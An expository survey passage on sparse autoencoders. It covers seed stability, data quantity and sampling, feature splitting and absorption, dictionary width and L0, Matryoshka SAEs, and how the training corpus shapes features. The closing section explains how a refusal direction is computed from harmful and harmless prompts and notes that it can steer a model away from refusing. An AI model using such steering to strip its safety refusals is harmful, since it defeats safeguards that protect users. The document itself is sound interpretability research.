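### Less text of the same kind

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues varied the amount of text but always took it from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. They trained four designs (ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka BatchTopK, a variant with nested groups of latents) on Gemma 2 2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B. They trained the reference dictionaries on 500 million tokens and the others on a random 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the activations (5, 25 or 50 million tokens).

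Reconstruction was nearly as good with very little data. On Gemma 2 2B, a BatchTopK dictionary of 16,384 latents with an L0 of 80 reached a loss recovered of 97.9 per cent with 5 million tokens, compared with 98.7 per cent for the reference. The latents themselves took much longer to settle. Under the criterion of Paulo and Belrose, the shares of latents that matched the 500-million-token reference were:

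| Model and design | 5M tokens | 25M tokens | 50M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| Gemma 2 2B, ReLU | 28% | 41% | 47% |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 1% | 9% | 18% |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 2% | 8% | 15% |

The small dictionaries had some relation to the reference. For the Gemma BatchTopK dictionary at 5 million tokens, matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave the same partner for 67 per cent of latents, but the average similarity of the matched decoder directions was only 0.45. Many latents had apparently moved only part of the way towards a particular reference latent. However, a partner with low similarity can represent something quite different. For example, one ReLU latent for medical topics was matched with a latent for mathematical expressions and code.

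These runs probably also started from the same random weights. In two of the three example pairs of matched latents that Ghosh and colleagues list, the latent has the same index number in both dictionaries, which would almost never happen by chance. If the runs did share starting weights, dictionaries with independent seeds would probably have agreed even less.

Dictionaries used to compare corpora need to be trained on the same amount of text. Otherwise a researcher could mistake the effect of a difference in quantity for the effect of a difference in content, even when the dictionaries have similar reconstruction scores.

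### Changing which activations count

Ghosh and colleagues also compared random sampling with farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly picks the activation farthest from those already chosen. This gives unusual activations more weight, which changes the training distribution $\mathcal{D}$ even though the text comes from the same source. On Gemma 2 2B, the activation vectors in a farthest-point sample of 5 million were on average 29 per cent longer than those in the full stream, while those in a random sample had the same average length as the stream.

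Training on the diverse samples made reconstruction worse. For the BatchTopK dictionary described above, it lowered the loss recovered with 5 million tokens from 97.9 to 95.1 per cent. But it led to higher automated interpretability scores in 79 per cent of matched comparisons across all models and designs. In this test, a language model describes a latent and then uses the description to predict where the latent fires.

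Sparsity may account for part of both effects. On test text, the dictionary trained on a random sample used about the intended 80 latents per token, while the one trained on the diverse sample used only 51. Using fewer latents makes reconstruction harder, and in the same experiments sparser dictionaries generally scored higher on interpretability. The comparison still shows that reweighting the activations from a single source is enough to change how a dictionary behaves.

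### When should two runs agree?

Ghosh and colleagues prove that a dictionary trained on a fixed fraction of the activations converges to the same latents as one trained on all of them, as the total number of activations grows, under four conditions:

- Both runs minimise the same loss, with the same settings and the same weight on each kind of activation.
- As the sample grows, the average loss on it approaches the average over the whole distribution, uniformly across all possible dictionaries.
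- Training gets ever closer to the lowest loss on its sample.
- Only one set of latents, apart from their order, achieves the lowest loss on the whole distribution, and clearly different sets have clearly higher losses.

Random sampling satisfies the theorem's condition on equal weights, but farthest-point sampling does not. Even for random sampling, the theorem does not specify how much data is enough, so it cannot be used to predict the match at 50 million tokens.

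The conditions also help explain the seed experiments. Two autoencoders trained on the same activations from different seeds minimise the same loss on the same sample, so differences in sampling cannot explain why their features differ. Either training stops at different local minima, where no small change to the weights improves the loss, or several dictionaries fit the text about equally well. Paulo and Belrose favour the first explanation, since the loss has many local minima and different starting points can lead to different ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence that the second contributes too.

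### Is the disagreement partly a choice of basis?

Suppose a model uses many directions that all lie in one plane. If negative scores are allowed, any two latents in the plane can rebuild every vector in it, as long as they don't lie along the same line. Two SAEs could therefore cover exactly the same plane without sharing any latents. If scores can't be negative, an SAE needs at least three latents to cover the plane, but it can still place them in many ways.

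Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial case of this kind with 100 features in 32 dimensions, 80 pointing in generic directions and 20 confined to a plane. They trained TopK SAEs on sums of eight features. The latents for the 80 generic features reappeared in nearly every run, while those for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Even so, the subspaces covered by the latents for those 20 were far more similar across runs than expected by chance.

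GPT-2's unstable latents share some of these properties. Their directions concentrate in fewer dimensions than those of stable latents. Effective rank measures this concentration by counting dimensions according to how evenly the directions spread over them. In sets of equal size, the effective rank of unstable latents was 59 to 65 per cent of the 768 available dimensions, compared with about 80 per cent for stable latents. The subspace that best fitted the unstable latents from one seed fitted those from other seeds almost as well.

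Unstable latents also contribute less to the reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted randomly chosen latents, removing four unstable latents for every stable one because unstable latents activate less often. Deleting stable latents still did far more harm to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Automated descriptions of what unstable latents respond to often concern spelling, such as words starting with "Tro", and 39 per cent of them contain the word "substring", compared with 11 per cent of those for stable latents.

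This evidence weakens the claim that two seeds find unrelated contents in a model, because much of what one dictionary captures with its unstable latents, the other captures with different latents in the same region. But 59 per cent of 768 dimensions is about 450, far more than the two of a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues also say they have not shown that every unstable latent arises this way. The deletion test gives averages over many latents, so a few unstable ones could still matter a great deal. An unmatched latent can also have a clear meaning, so a researcher looking for a particular concept may find a latent for it with one seed and none with another.

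Lim and colleagues checked whether matched latents are merely neighbours in a shared region. Matched latents fired on nearly the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the correlation between a latent and its second-best match was close to zero. This suggests that, at least for stable latents, the dictionaries share individual directions as well as the space they cover.

### Attempts to make dictionaries repeatable

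Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, change three parts of the TopK design. Standard TopK allows only positive scores, so a dictionary may need one latent for a direction and another for its opposite. Their version, called iSAE, uses AbsTopK, an existing variant that keeps the $k$ scores that are largest in absolute value, whether positive or negative. It also penalises overlap between latents that are likely to fire together. For a set $S$ of such latents with directions of length 1, the penalty is equivalent to

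$$R(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{\substack{i,j \in S \\ i \ne j}} (d_i \cdot d_j)^2$$

which is zero when all the directions are at right angles. A further version, iSAE-ME, replaces the one-pass encoder with one that refines its scores over five steps.

They trained each version several times on Pythia-160M, with 4,096 latents and 40 active per token. They then paired the latents of each two runs and measured the average similarity of their directions. They also measured how far the runs agreed on which latents fire, by dividing the number of latents active in both runs by the number active in either:

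| Version | Reconstruction error | Similarity of directions | Overlap of active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

An overlap of 0.398 means that the two TopK runs shared about 23 of the 40 latents active on a typical token. The two AbsTopK runs shared about 31. Allowing negative scores therefore accounts for the whole gain on this model, and adding the penalty reduced that gain. The five-step encoder made dictionaries almost perfectly repeatable on artificial data with independent random directions, but on Pythia its dictionaries had the lowest error and were the least repeatable. Nelson and colleagues attribute the low repeatability to difficulties in training.

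Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, constrain how each latent's encoder row $w_i$ relates to its decoder direction $d_i$. Ordinary training lets the two drift apart, and many latents end up with $w_i \cdot d_i$ near zero. Suppose a dictionary has a single latent and no offsets, and the activation is $x = f d$. The encoder computes $w \cdot x = f\,(w \cdot d)$, which equals the correct score $f$ only if $w \cdot d = 1$. Aligned training imposes this condition on every latent by learning a free vector $a_i$ and setting

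$$w_i = a_i + \frac{1 - a_i \cdot d_i}{\lVert d_i \rVert^2}\,d_i$$

On Gemma 2 2B, the resulting 65,000-latent dictionaries were more similar across seeds throughout training. Brzozowski and Chung plot this gain but do not report a figure for it. The method also nearly eliminates latents that never fire. These latents receive little useful training and may keep near-random directions, so removing them could by itself raise the average similarity.

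Gerasimov and colleagues instead pool the latents from runs with many different seeds, remove near-duplicates, keep the 16,384 that recur most often and briefly train the resulting dictionary. This dictionary has far fewer unstable latents than an ordinary one and explains almost as much variance, but building it requires training several dictionaries first.

### Using the baseline to judge a change of text

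Suppose a dictionary trained on medical notes and one trained on computer code share 30 per cent of their latents. If two dictionaries trained on the same kind of text, whether notes or code, share 90 per cent, the change of text has made a large difference. If they share only 35 per cent, nearly all of the disagreement would have occurred even if the text had stayed the same.

The same reasoning applies to a single latent, using its reappearance probability. If a latent reappears in 95 per cent of runs on the original corpus and changing the corpus has no effect, the chance that it will be missing from three independent runs on the new corpus is $0.05^3$, or 1 in 8,000. For a latent that reappears in only 5 per cent of runs, the chance is $0.95^3$, about 86 per cent, so its absence would be almost no evidence that changing the text had an effect.

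The existing baselines may overstate how closely features match across runs on the same kind of text. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all presented the activations in the same order to every seed. Lim and colleagues suspect that this makes dictionaries easier to match, though they did not test a different order. Changing the corpus also changes the sequence of activations, so a fairer baseline would use different samples of the same kind of text as well as different seeds. Starting two runs from the same weights can also make them look more alike. Brzozowski and Chung report that this explains the apparent stability of archetypal SAEs, a design that ties latents to examples in the data.

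### Repeatable on one corpus

Even perfect agreement between dictionaries trained with different seeds would not show how much a dictionary depends on its corpus. A new seed changes where training starts, but the loss still averages over the same text. In the earlier example with four features and room for two latents, every seed would produce the same features within each corpus, but the dictionaries for the two corpora would have no features in common.

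Nelson and colleagues' guarantee has the same limit. They prove that two dictionaries with low reconstruction error must nearly agree if latents that fire together are close to perpendicular and latents fire in sufficiently varied combinations. Both the conditions and the conclusion concern activations from a single distribution of text.

Repeatability also depends on the language model. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although automated descriptions of the latents could still score well. Stable latents in the trained model must therefore reflect something that GPT-2 learned, but they may still combine things that GPT-2 represents separately. For example, if all the Latin in a corpus is legal maxims, 96 runs could all learn the same latent that merges Latin with legal maxims.

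## What happens to the features when the dictionary gets larger?

A wider dictionary trained on the same text can add latents for rarer features and also change the latents found by a narrower one. A general latent may split into several specific ones, or it may keep its apparent meaning but stop firing on some of the tokens it should cover. Researchers disagree about whether these changes happen at every width, or only when a dictionary has too few latents or too few of them active at once.

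### Feature splitting

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a one-layer transformer, using text from the Pile. They found that one latent in a small dictionary can become several in a larger one, which they called feature splitting. Their best-known example is base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary of 512 latents had one for base64, which seemed to fire on every token of such strings. The dictionary of 4,096 had three, which together covered about the same tokens. One fired more on letters and another more on digits. The third fired on base64 strings that decode to ordinary text, though at first it seemed to follow no rule. The dictionary of 16,384 had many more base64 latents.

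The new latents can reflect real distinctions in the model. For example, the latent for digits promotes a digit as the next token less than the latent for letters does. This makes sense because the tokenizer would have joined two adjacent digits into one token, so a single-digit token is rarely followed by another digit.

Bricken and colleagues traced latents for mathematics and physics from narrow to wide dictionaries and found that latents could merge as well as split, so splitting doesn't always produce a neat tree. They conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited width would return an idealised set of features, and that narrower dictionaries return coarser versions of them. If so, a small dictionary would be a usable summary of the model, and the choice of width would matter less than it seems.

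### Absorption

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied a less visible problem. They prompted Gemma 2 2B to name the first letter of a token and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify the letter from the model's activations. They then looked for latents in Gemma Scope that also identified the letter.

The features for some letters had split harmlessly. One dictionary had a latent for lowercase "l" and another for capital "L", and a researcher could easily find both. But a latent in layer 3 that appeared to represent "starts with S" failed to fire on the word "short", even though the probe classified the word correctly and the model could spell it. A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction had a similarity of 0.12 to the probe's, about a fifth of the main latent's similarity. But it fired about five times as strongly as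 the main latent does when active, so it contributed about as much to the "starts with S" direction.

Chanin and colleagues tested whether the model used this component by setting the "short" latent to zero, which greatly weakened the model's preference for the correct letter. When they removed the probe's direction from the latent before setting it to zero, the effect was no longer significant, so the specific latent had absorbed the general feature.

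The sparsity penalty explains why. Let $f_1$ be the parent feature "starts with S" and $f_2$ the child feature "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The child never occurs without the parent, so the activation is either $f_1$ or $f_1 + f_2$, ignoring other features. Chanin and colleagues consider a family of encoders and decoders with a degree of absorption $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

$$w_1 = f_1 - \delta f_2, \quad d_1 = f_1, \qquad w_2 = f_2, \quad d_2 = f_2 + \delta f_1$$

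When only the parent is present, the two latents have scores of 1 and 0. When both features are present, the scores are $1-\delta$ and 1, and the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)\,f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$. If a share $p_{10}$ of tokens has only the parent and a share $p_{11}$ has both, the average L1 penalty is proportional to

$$p_{10} + (2-\delta)\,p_{11}$$

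This is lowest at $\delta = 1$, where the parent latent is inactive whenever the child is present. The SAE then uses one active latent for "short" instead of two. In the proof, $d_2$ can grow longer than 1, but the conclusion also holds if its length is fixed, because the sum of the scores on "short" still falls from 2 to $\sqrt{2}$.

The proof depends on how features occur together. "Short" starts with S in any corpus, but other concepts may be nested only in a particular one, as Latin was when the only Latin was legal maxims. The nesting does not have to be perfect. In an artificial model, Chanin and colleagues let the child occur without the parent 5 per cent of the time. The parent latent then fired at 0.67 when both were present, compared with 1.00 when the parent was alone. A latent can therefore fire more weakly, but still fire, if one concept usually accompanies another in the corpus.

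Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their measure is conservative, because it counts a case only if the main latents are completely inactive and a single other latent clearly dominates. Because of absorption, an inactive latent is weak evidence that the model lacks the information, a point that Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) also make in their survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. Splitting is equally weak evidence about how the model organises its concepts. Dorrell argues that the training objective forces hierarchies to split, so a missing general latent does not show that the network lacks a hierarchy.

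### Novel latents and refined ones

The extra latents in a wider dictionary could divide old concepts more finely or cover new ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, separated the two cases by moving latents from wider dictionaries into narrower ones, a method they call stitching. They trained eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, all on the same web text.

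For each latent in the wider dictionary, they found the most similar decoder direction in the narrower one. Adding latents with a similarity below 0.7 usually reduced the narrower dictionary's reconstruction error, so they called these latents novel. Adding latents with a higher similarity usually increased the error, because the dictionary then represented the same information twice. They called these reconstruction latents, and swapped them in for their counterparts in the narrower dictionary instead of adding them.

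In a dictionary of 1,536 latents, 657 (43 per cent) were novel compared with a dictionary of 768. One fired on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10 per cent, about half of the difference in error between the two dictionaries.

Leask and colleagues also compared dictionaries of equal size and found that 94 per cent of latents had a counterpart above the threshold. Chance differences between runs would therefore account for only a small part of the 43 per cent. The narrower dictionary was missing features, which agrees with the frequency argument.

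Many of the reconstruction latents were finer versions of a single old latent, but some resembled several old latents at once, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square". Swapping them in for the old latents they resembled almost always reduced the number of active latents.

### Taking latents apart

If some latents are combinations, we should be able to break them into parts. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of one GPT-2 dictionary, treating each direction as a data point. This meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

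The parts explained 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions. To test whether the parts were meaningful, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of them and asked it to choose which of five latents they belonged to. It was right 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width. The researchers concluded that narrow dictionaries are incomplete, that latents in wide ones are often not basic, and that no single width gives a complete list of basic units. They recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task.

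The evidence that narrow dictionaries are incomplete is stronger than the evidence that latents are not basic units. The meta-SAE left 45 per cent of the variance unexplained, and some of that could be specific to Einstein. Related latents may also share a direction because the model represents them similarly, as Bricken and colleagues expect for features that lead to similar predictions. Another possible explanation is absorption. If the "scientist" feature is active whenever the Einstein feature is, an Einstein latent can absorb the scientist direction even though the model represents the two separately. In that case the SAE created the combination, and a better-trained dictionary might undo it.

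### Do the general latents come back?

Peng and colleagues' atomic theory predicts that a wide enough dictionary will contain both general and specific features. They tested this on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents.

At a width of 4,096, 73 per cent of the Gemini latents and 69 per cent of the Nemotron latents had a match in all five wider dictionaries, counting as a match any latent whose direction had a similarity of at least 0.7. When latents were matched by when they fire instead, the shares were 60 and 66 per cent. Most latents therefore evidently persisted when the dictionary became 32 times wider, and common latents were more likely to do so. In the GPT-2 experiments on random seeds, the average latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of other dictionaries of the same width, but the models and designs differ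 too much for a strict comparison.

This doesn't contradict the stitching results, because a wider dictionary can keep most of the old latents and still have many new ones. Leask and colleagues asked how many latents in the wider dictionary were new, while Peng and colleagues asked how many from the narrower one remained. The disagreement is about whether the combinations disappear.

Peng and colleagues looked for known hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species. On average, latents matched the categories best at the two largest widths, at every level of the hierarchy. Some general latents disappeared and then returned. The table gives the share of inputs with each beginning on which the main latent for initial "a" fired in the Gemini dictionaries:

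| Width | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At the middle width, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" activated on most of those inputs in place of the general "a" latent. Each one's direction combined the specific beginning with the general "a". Someone who stopped at 2,048 latents would conclude that the general feature had split permanently.

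Peng and colleagues call such mixtures molecules and explain them with a family of three features: pet, dog and cat. With one latent for the family, the best direction is mostly "pet" with a little "dog" and "cat", and it fires on both dogs and cats. With two latents, the best choices are "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no latent fires on all pets. With three, the dictionary can have separate latents for pet, dog and cat, which restores the general one.

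Peng and colleagues broke latents in narrow dictionaries into parts by using the latents of the widest dictionary as stand-ins for the true features. The weak point in this account is its assumption that the widest dictionary's latents are themselves basic. There is some support for the assumption, since the median similarity between latents for different beginnings starting with "a" fell from 0.144 at a width of about 32,000 to 0.008 at 131,072, as expected if they no longer share an "a" component. A stronger test would be to train a meta-SAE on the widest dictionary and see whether that dictionary's latents still split into parts.

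### The number of active latents

In these experiments, the number of active latents increased with width. Peng and colleagues allowed 32 per text for widths up to 4,096, then 64, and 128 at the two largest widths. When they gave the narrower dictionaries as many active latents as the widest, the dip for initial "a" disappeared. They suggest that feature splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents, so an apparent effect of width may be an effect of L0.

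*Sparse but Wrong* shows how an L0 that is too low causes an SAE to mix features. In an artificial model with 50 known features, 11 were active at a time on average. An SAE with the correct features but an L0 of 5 had a reconstruction error of 4.88. An SAE trained at the same L0 had an error of 2.73, although its latents were mixtures. When an SAE can't use a separate latent for every feature present, its error is lower if the latents it does use also include a little of the features that usually occur alongside their own. In another test, an SAE that started from the correct features moved away from them when its L0 was 1.8 instead of 2.

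The mixtures follow the correlations in the training data. When one feature tended to occur with four others, the latents for those four each gained a positive component of the first feature, or a negative one if it tended not to occur with them. So when L0 is too low, the contents of every latent depend partly on which other concepts appear alongside its own in the training text.

Mixed latents share components, so their directions are more similar. *Sparse but Wrong* uses the average similarity between pairs of latents, ignoring sign, to look for a suitable L0. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, similarity rose sharply when L0 fell much below about 200. Using a few latents to detect known concepts worked best near the same L0. The method is better at ruling out values that are clearly too low than at finding an exact optimum.

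A low L0 may have affected the evidence about basic units. The two Gemma 2 2B dictionaries that Leask and colleagues stitched together came from layer 12 and had L0s of about 42, while *Sparse but Wrong* puts the best value for that layer at 200 or more. Their GPT-2 dictionaries had L0s between 35 and 44 at every width. The best L0 for GPT-2 is unknown, but if it is higher, the meta-SAE may have been splitting mixtures that formed because too few latents could be active. Their experiments therefore show that widening a dictionary at a nearly constant L0 does not produce basic units, but they don't show whether raising L0 along with the width would.

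Allowing more active latents is not a safe remedy either. Lamsiyah and colleagues report an artificial test with 128 known features in which TopK recovered 98 per cent of them with 20 active latents but only 23 per cent with 50. The best number of active latents (L0) may also depend on the concept. Chanin and colleagues found the cleanest first-letter latents at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the earlier layers of Gemma 2 2B and 50 to 100 in the later ones, well below 200.

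### Embeddings and the residual stream

The evidence that general latents return comes from embedding models, and it may not apply to the residual stream of a chat model. An embedding model represents each text with a single vector and is trained to place related texts close together. The residual stream has a vector for every token and has to represent details of the current token and its grammatical role as well as the topic of the passage. In a chat model, it also has to represent whose turn it is and what the user has asked for.

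Many of these features are nested in the way that causes absorption, because a given token always has the same spelling. Embeddings contain some information about spelling too, as the test with initial "a" shows, but there is less reason for them to distinguish one occurrence of "the" from another. Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred latents in one wide dictionary that responded mainly to "the" in different contexts. The residual stream may also have more features present at once, or a number that varies more from token to token, which would make L0 harder to choose. Finally, Peng and colleagues trained their dictionaries on 13 datasets that had been used to fine-tune the Nemotron model, so the text was unusually well suited to that model.

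### Matryoshka SAEs

*Sparse but Wrong* and the atomic theory both suggest that better settings would reduce splitting and absorption. Matryoshka SAEs change the training objective instead. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a dictionary made of nested groups, like Russian dolls. The first $m_1$ latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first $m_2$, and so on up to the full width. The reconstruction part of the loss is

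$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \Big\lVert x - b_{\text{dec}} - \sum_{i=1}^{m_k} f_i(x)\,d_i \Big\rVert_2^2$$

The smallest group has few latents, so it does best with general features.

The earlier example with "short" shows why the nested loss discourages absorption. Suppose the latent for "starts with S" is in the first group and the latent for "short" is in the second. On the word "short", the first group alone produces $(1-\delta)f_1$, so absorption adds $\delta^2$ to its error and saves $\lambda\delta$ in penalty. The best degree of absorption is therefore $\delta = \lambda/2$ instead of 1. When $\lambda = 0.1$, this is 0.05, so a little absorption remains. If both latents are in the same group, the nested loss does not discourage absorption between them.

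In an artificial test with parent and child features, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* found that a standard SAE absorbed the parent while a Matryoshka SAE avoided this. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) summarises SAEBench results on Gemma 2 2B, where Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption and splitting than other designs, with competitive reconstruction, and their scores improved or held steady as width increased. The paper notes that the design does not fully solve these problems. The design also doesn't remove the influence of the training text, because the features that most reduce the first group's error are the ones that are strong and common in that text.

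### Width relative to the text

Whether a dictionary counts as large depends on what its training text contains. Suppose a concept occurs only in medical text, which makes up 1 per cent of a broad corpus. The concept is then 100 times as frequent in the medical text alone. Templeton and colleagues found that the number of live latents needed to capture a concept is roughly inversely proportional to the concept's frequency. By that rule, a dictionary with 100,000 live latents trained on medical text would capture medical concepts that need 10 million on the broad corpus. This is only a rough extrapolation, because the rule comes from one model and broad text.

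Some of the added latents would represent rare medical concepts, and some might split common ones more finely. A combination of two common features can take the place of a rare one, as in the earlier calculation with three latents, and removing text that contains the rare feature makes this more likely.

A narrow corpus can also make a concept look split, even in a small dictionary. In a corpus of only base64, the decoder's offset could absorb the general base64 feature, like the feature for English in the corpus of medical notes. Only latents for letters, digits and encoded text might then remain.

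Latents can become very specific in wide dictionaries. Bricken and colleagues found several that together followed a stock phrase from software licences, but only in dictionaries with many latents. Even at a width of 4,096, one latent fired mainly on an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations, which showed how much scientific writing the Pile contains. But the transformer was also trained on the Pile, so these latents may reflect what the model learned as well as the text used to train the SAE.

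Whether narrow text causes finer splitting at a fixed width is still a conjecture. The experiments on splitting and absorption described here varied the width or L0, and did not count how many latents each concept received on narrow and broad text. A direct test would be to train dictionaries of the same width on both, with the same number of tokens and a suitable L0 for each, then measure splitting and absorption for concepts that occur in both corpora. If the conjecture is right, reducing the width on the narrow corpus should reverse part of the effect.

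## Do dictionaries trained on different text find the same features in one model?

In the invented example with four features, two dictionaries for the same model had no latents in common, because the topics that dominated one corpus were rare in the other. Real corpora overlap much more. In experiments on real models, dictionaries trained on different text share many latents, but one trained on unsuitable text can lack a latent for something central to the model's behavior.

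### Web text and chat logs

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained two SAEs on the residual stream in the middle of the 24 layers of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. Both were ReLU SAEs with 32,768 latents, each trained on 400 million tokens with identical settings. One was trained on the Pile and the other on LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between people and various chat models.

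A chat model takes input in a fixed format, with special markers around each turn of the conversation. Kissane and colleagues applied this format to both corpora, so each passage from the Pile looked like an instruction from a user. The difference between the dictionaries therefore can't come from one of them having been trained on text without the markers.

They tested each dictionary on 20 samples of 2,048 tokens from each corpus:

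| Training corpus | Test text | L0 | Explained variance | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | Chat logs | 57 | 81.2% | 96.2% |
| Pile | Chat logs | 75 | 75.4% | 95.1% |
| Chat logs | Pile | 71 | 74.2% | 93.7% |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 80.8% | 97.1% |

Each dictionary explains about 81 per cent of the variance on its own kind of text. On the other kind, it explains 74 to 75 per cent, and more latents are active per token. The losses are modest, and someone looking for a general-purpose dictionary might accept them. But the scores are averages over all tokens, so they would hardly change if a dictionary handled one rare concept badly.

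### The refusal direction

To look for such a concept, Kissane and colleagues needed something they knew the model represented. They chose the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues had found without using SAEs. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models* (2025) summarises that work as showing that a model's refusal behaviour can be extracted as a single direction, which is highly effective for steering the model towards or away from refusing.

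The direction is a difference between two averages. Kissane and colleagues took 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, recorded the activation at the last token of each, and computed

$$r = \mathbb{E}[x_{\text{harm}}] - \mathbb{E}[x_{\text{safe}}]$$

They then passed the same activations through each SAE and took the difference between the average reconstructions. The decoder's offset cancels, which leaves a weighted sum of latent directions:

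$$\hat{r} = \sum_i \mu_i\,d_i, \qquad \mu_i = \mathbb{E}[f_i(x_{\text{harm}})] - \mathbb{E}[f_i(x_{\text{safe}})]$$

A latent with a large positive $\mu_i$ fires more strongly on harmful instructions than on harmless ones, and a large negative $\mu_i$ means the reverse. The chat dictionary reconstructed the true direction more closely, in both cosine similarity and relative squared error, even though it uses fewer latents on chat text.

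A dictionary is most useful if a few latents are enough, because a person can then read them. To test this, Kissane and colleagues kept only the $k$ latents with the largest $\mu_i$, ignoring sign, and chose new coefficients $c_i$ to make the relative error as small as possible:

$$\frac{\lVert r - \sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i d_i \rVert_2^2}{\lVert r \rVert_2^2}$$

With a single latent, the smallest possible error is $1 - \cos^2(r, d)$, so it depends only on the angle between the latent and the refusal direction. A latent with a cosine similarity of 0.9 would leave an error of 19 per cent, and one with 0.5 would leave 75 per cent. Adding latents cannot increase this minimum.

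It took more than 32 latents from the Pile dictionary to do better than one latent from the chat dictionary. The Pile dictionary captures part of the refusal direction, but spreads that part over so many latents that refusal is hard to recognise.

### What the latents respond to

Kissane and colleagues examined the three latents with the largest $\mu_i$ in each dictionary by reading the passages that activated them most, out of about 4 million tokens of chat logs:

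| Dictionary | $\mu_i$ | Where the latent fires |
|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | 1.55 | Turn markers after a harmful request, just before a refusal |
| Chat logs | 0.92 | The same, often when the request is sexual |
| Chat logs | −0.79 | Turn markers after a harmless request |
| Pile | 1.18 | Turn markers, often after the assistant's reply |
| Pile | 0.99 | Line breaks and some turn markers, often in text about chemistry |
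| Pile | −0.84 | Turn markers after a harmless request |

The latents from the chat dictionary explain the refusal direction simply, as separating the ends of harmful requests from the ends of harmless ones. The top two latents from the Pile dictionary have no clear connection with refusal. These interpretations come from a brief inspection, as Kissane and colleagues point out, and could be wrong in detail.

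Both dictionaries have a latent for the end of a harmless request. This fits the frequency argument. The formatting turned every Pile passage into an instruction, so the Pile dictionary would have been trained on many harmless endings and very few harmful ones.

The Pile latent whose direction is closest to refusal is not among these three. It often fires on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", wherever they occur in an instruction, and seems to represent references to harm in general. Kissane and colleagues suggest that web text often mentions harmful things but rarely contains harmful instructions, so the SAE would waste one of its about 32,000 latents if it used it for such instructions. When they intervened on the model, the closest latent from the chat dictionary affected refusals more than the closest latent from the Pile dictionary.

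### Model version or corpus?

The chat dictionary might have done better simply because chat logs suit a chat model. To compare the effect of the text with that of the model, Kissane and colleagues trained two more SAEs on the base version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, with the same tokens, formatting and settings. On its own kind of text, each of the four dictionaries had nearly the same ordinary scores:

| | Trained on chat logs | Trained on the Pile |
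|---|---|---|
| Chat model | L0 57, 81.2% explained | L0 63, 80.8% explained |
| Base model | L0 54, 80.1% explained | L0 56, 79.3% explained |

They scored all four against the same refusal direction, taken from the chat model. This should favour the dictionaries trained on that model. Yet the dictionary trained on the base model with chat logs reconstructed the direction better than the one trained on the chat model with the Pile. It also had a single latent closer to the direction than any in that dictionary. For this feature, then, having the right text mattered more than having the right version of the model. (Whether a dictionary transfers between versions when the text stays the same is a separate question.)

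The comparison covers only one change of text and one change of weights. Web pages and chat logs differ a great deal, while further training may have changed a model of this size only a little. More similar corpora, or a chat model that had changed more in training, could reverse which change has the larger effect.

### How far does the refusal result extend?

Kissane and colleagues tested one small model and trained one SAE for each combination of model and corpus. Rare latents tend to be less stable across seeds, so an unlucky seed could have left the Pile dictionary without a refusal latent that another run would have found. This is less likely because Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU dictionaries vary less with the seed than TopK ones. The chat data results also make it less likely. Kissane and colleagues trained a third dictionary on chat data, using only the users' instructions, and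 it beat the Pile dictionary on many of the same tests with just 100 million tokens, so three separate runs on chat data did better than the Pile run on the chat model. Showing that the Pile result was typical would still take several runs on the Pile.

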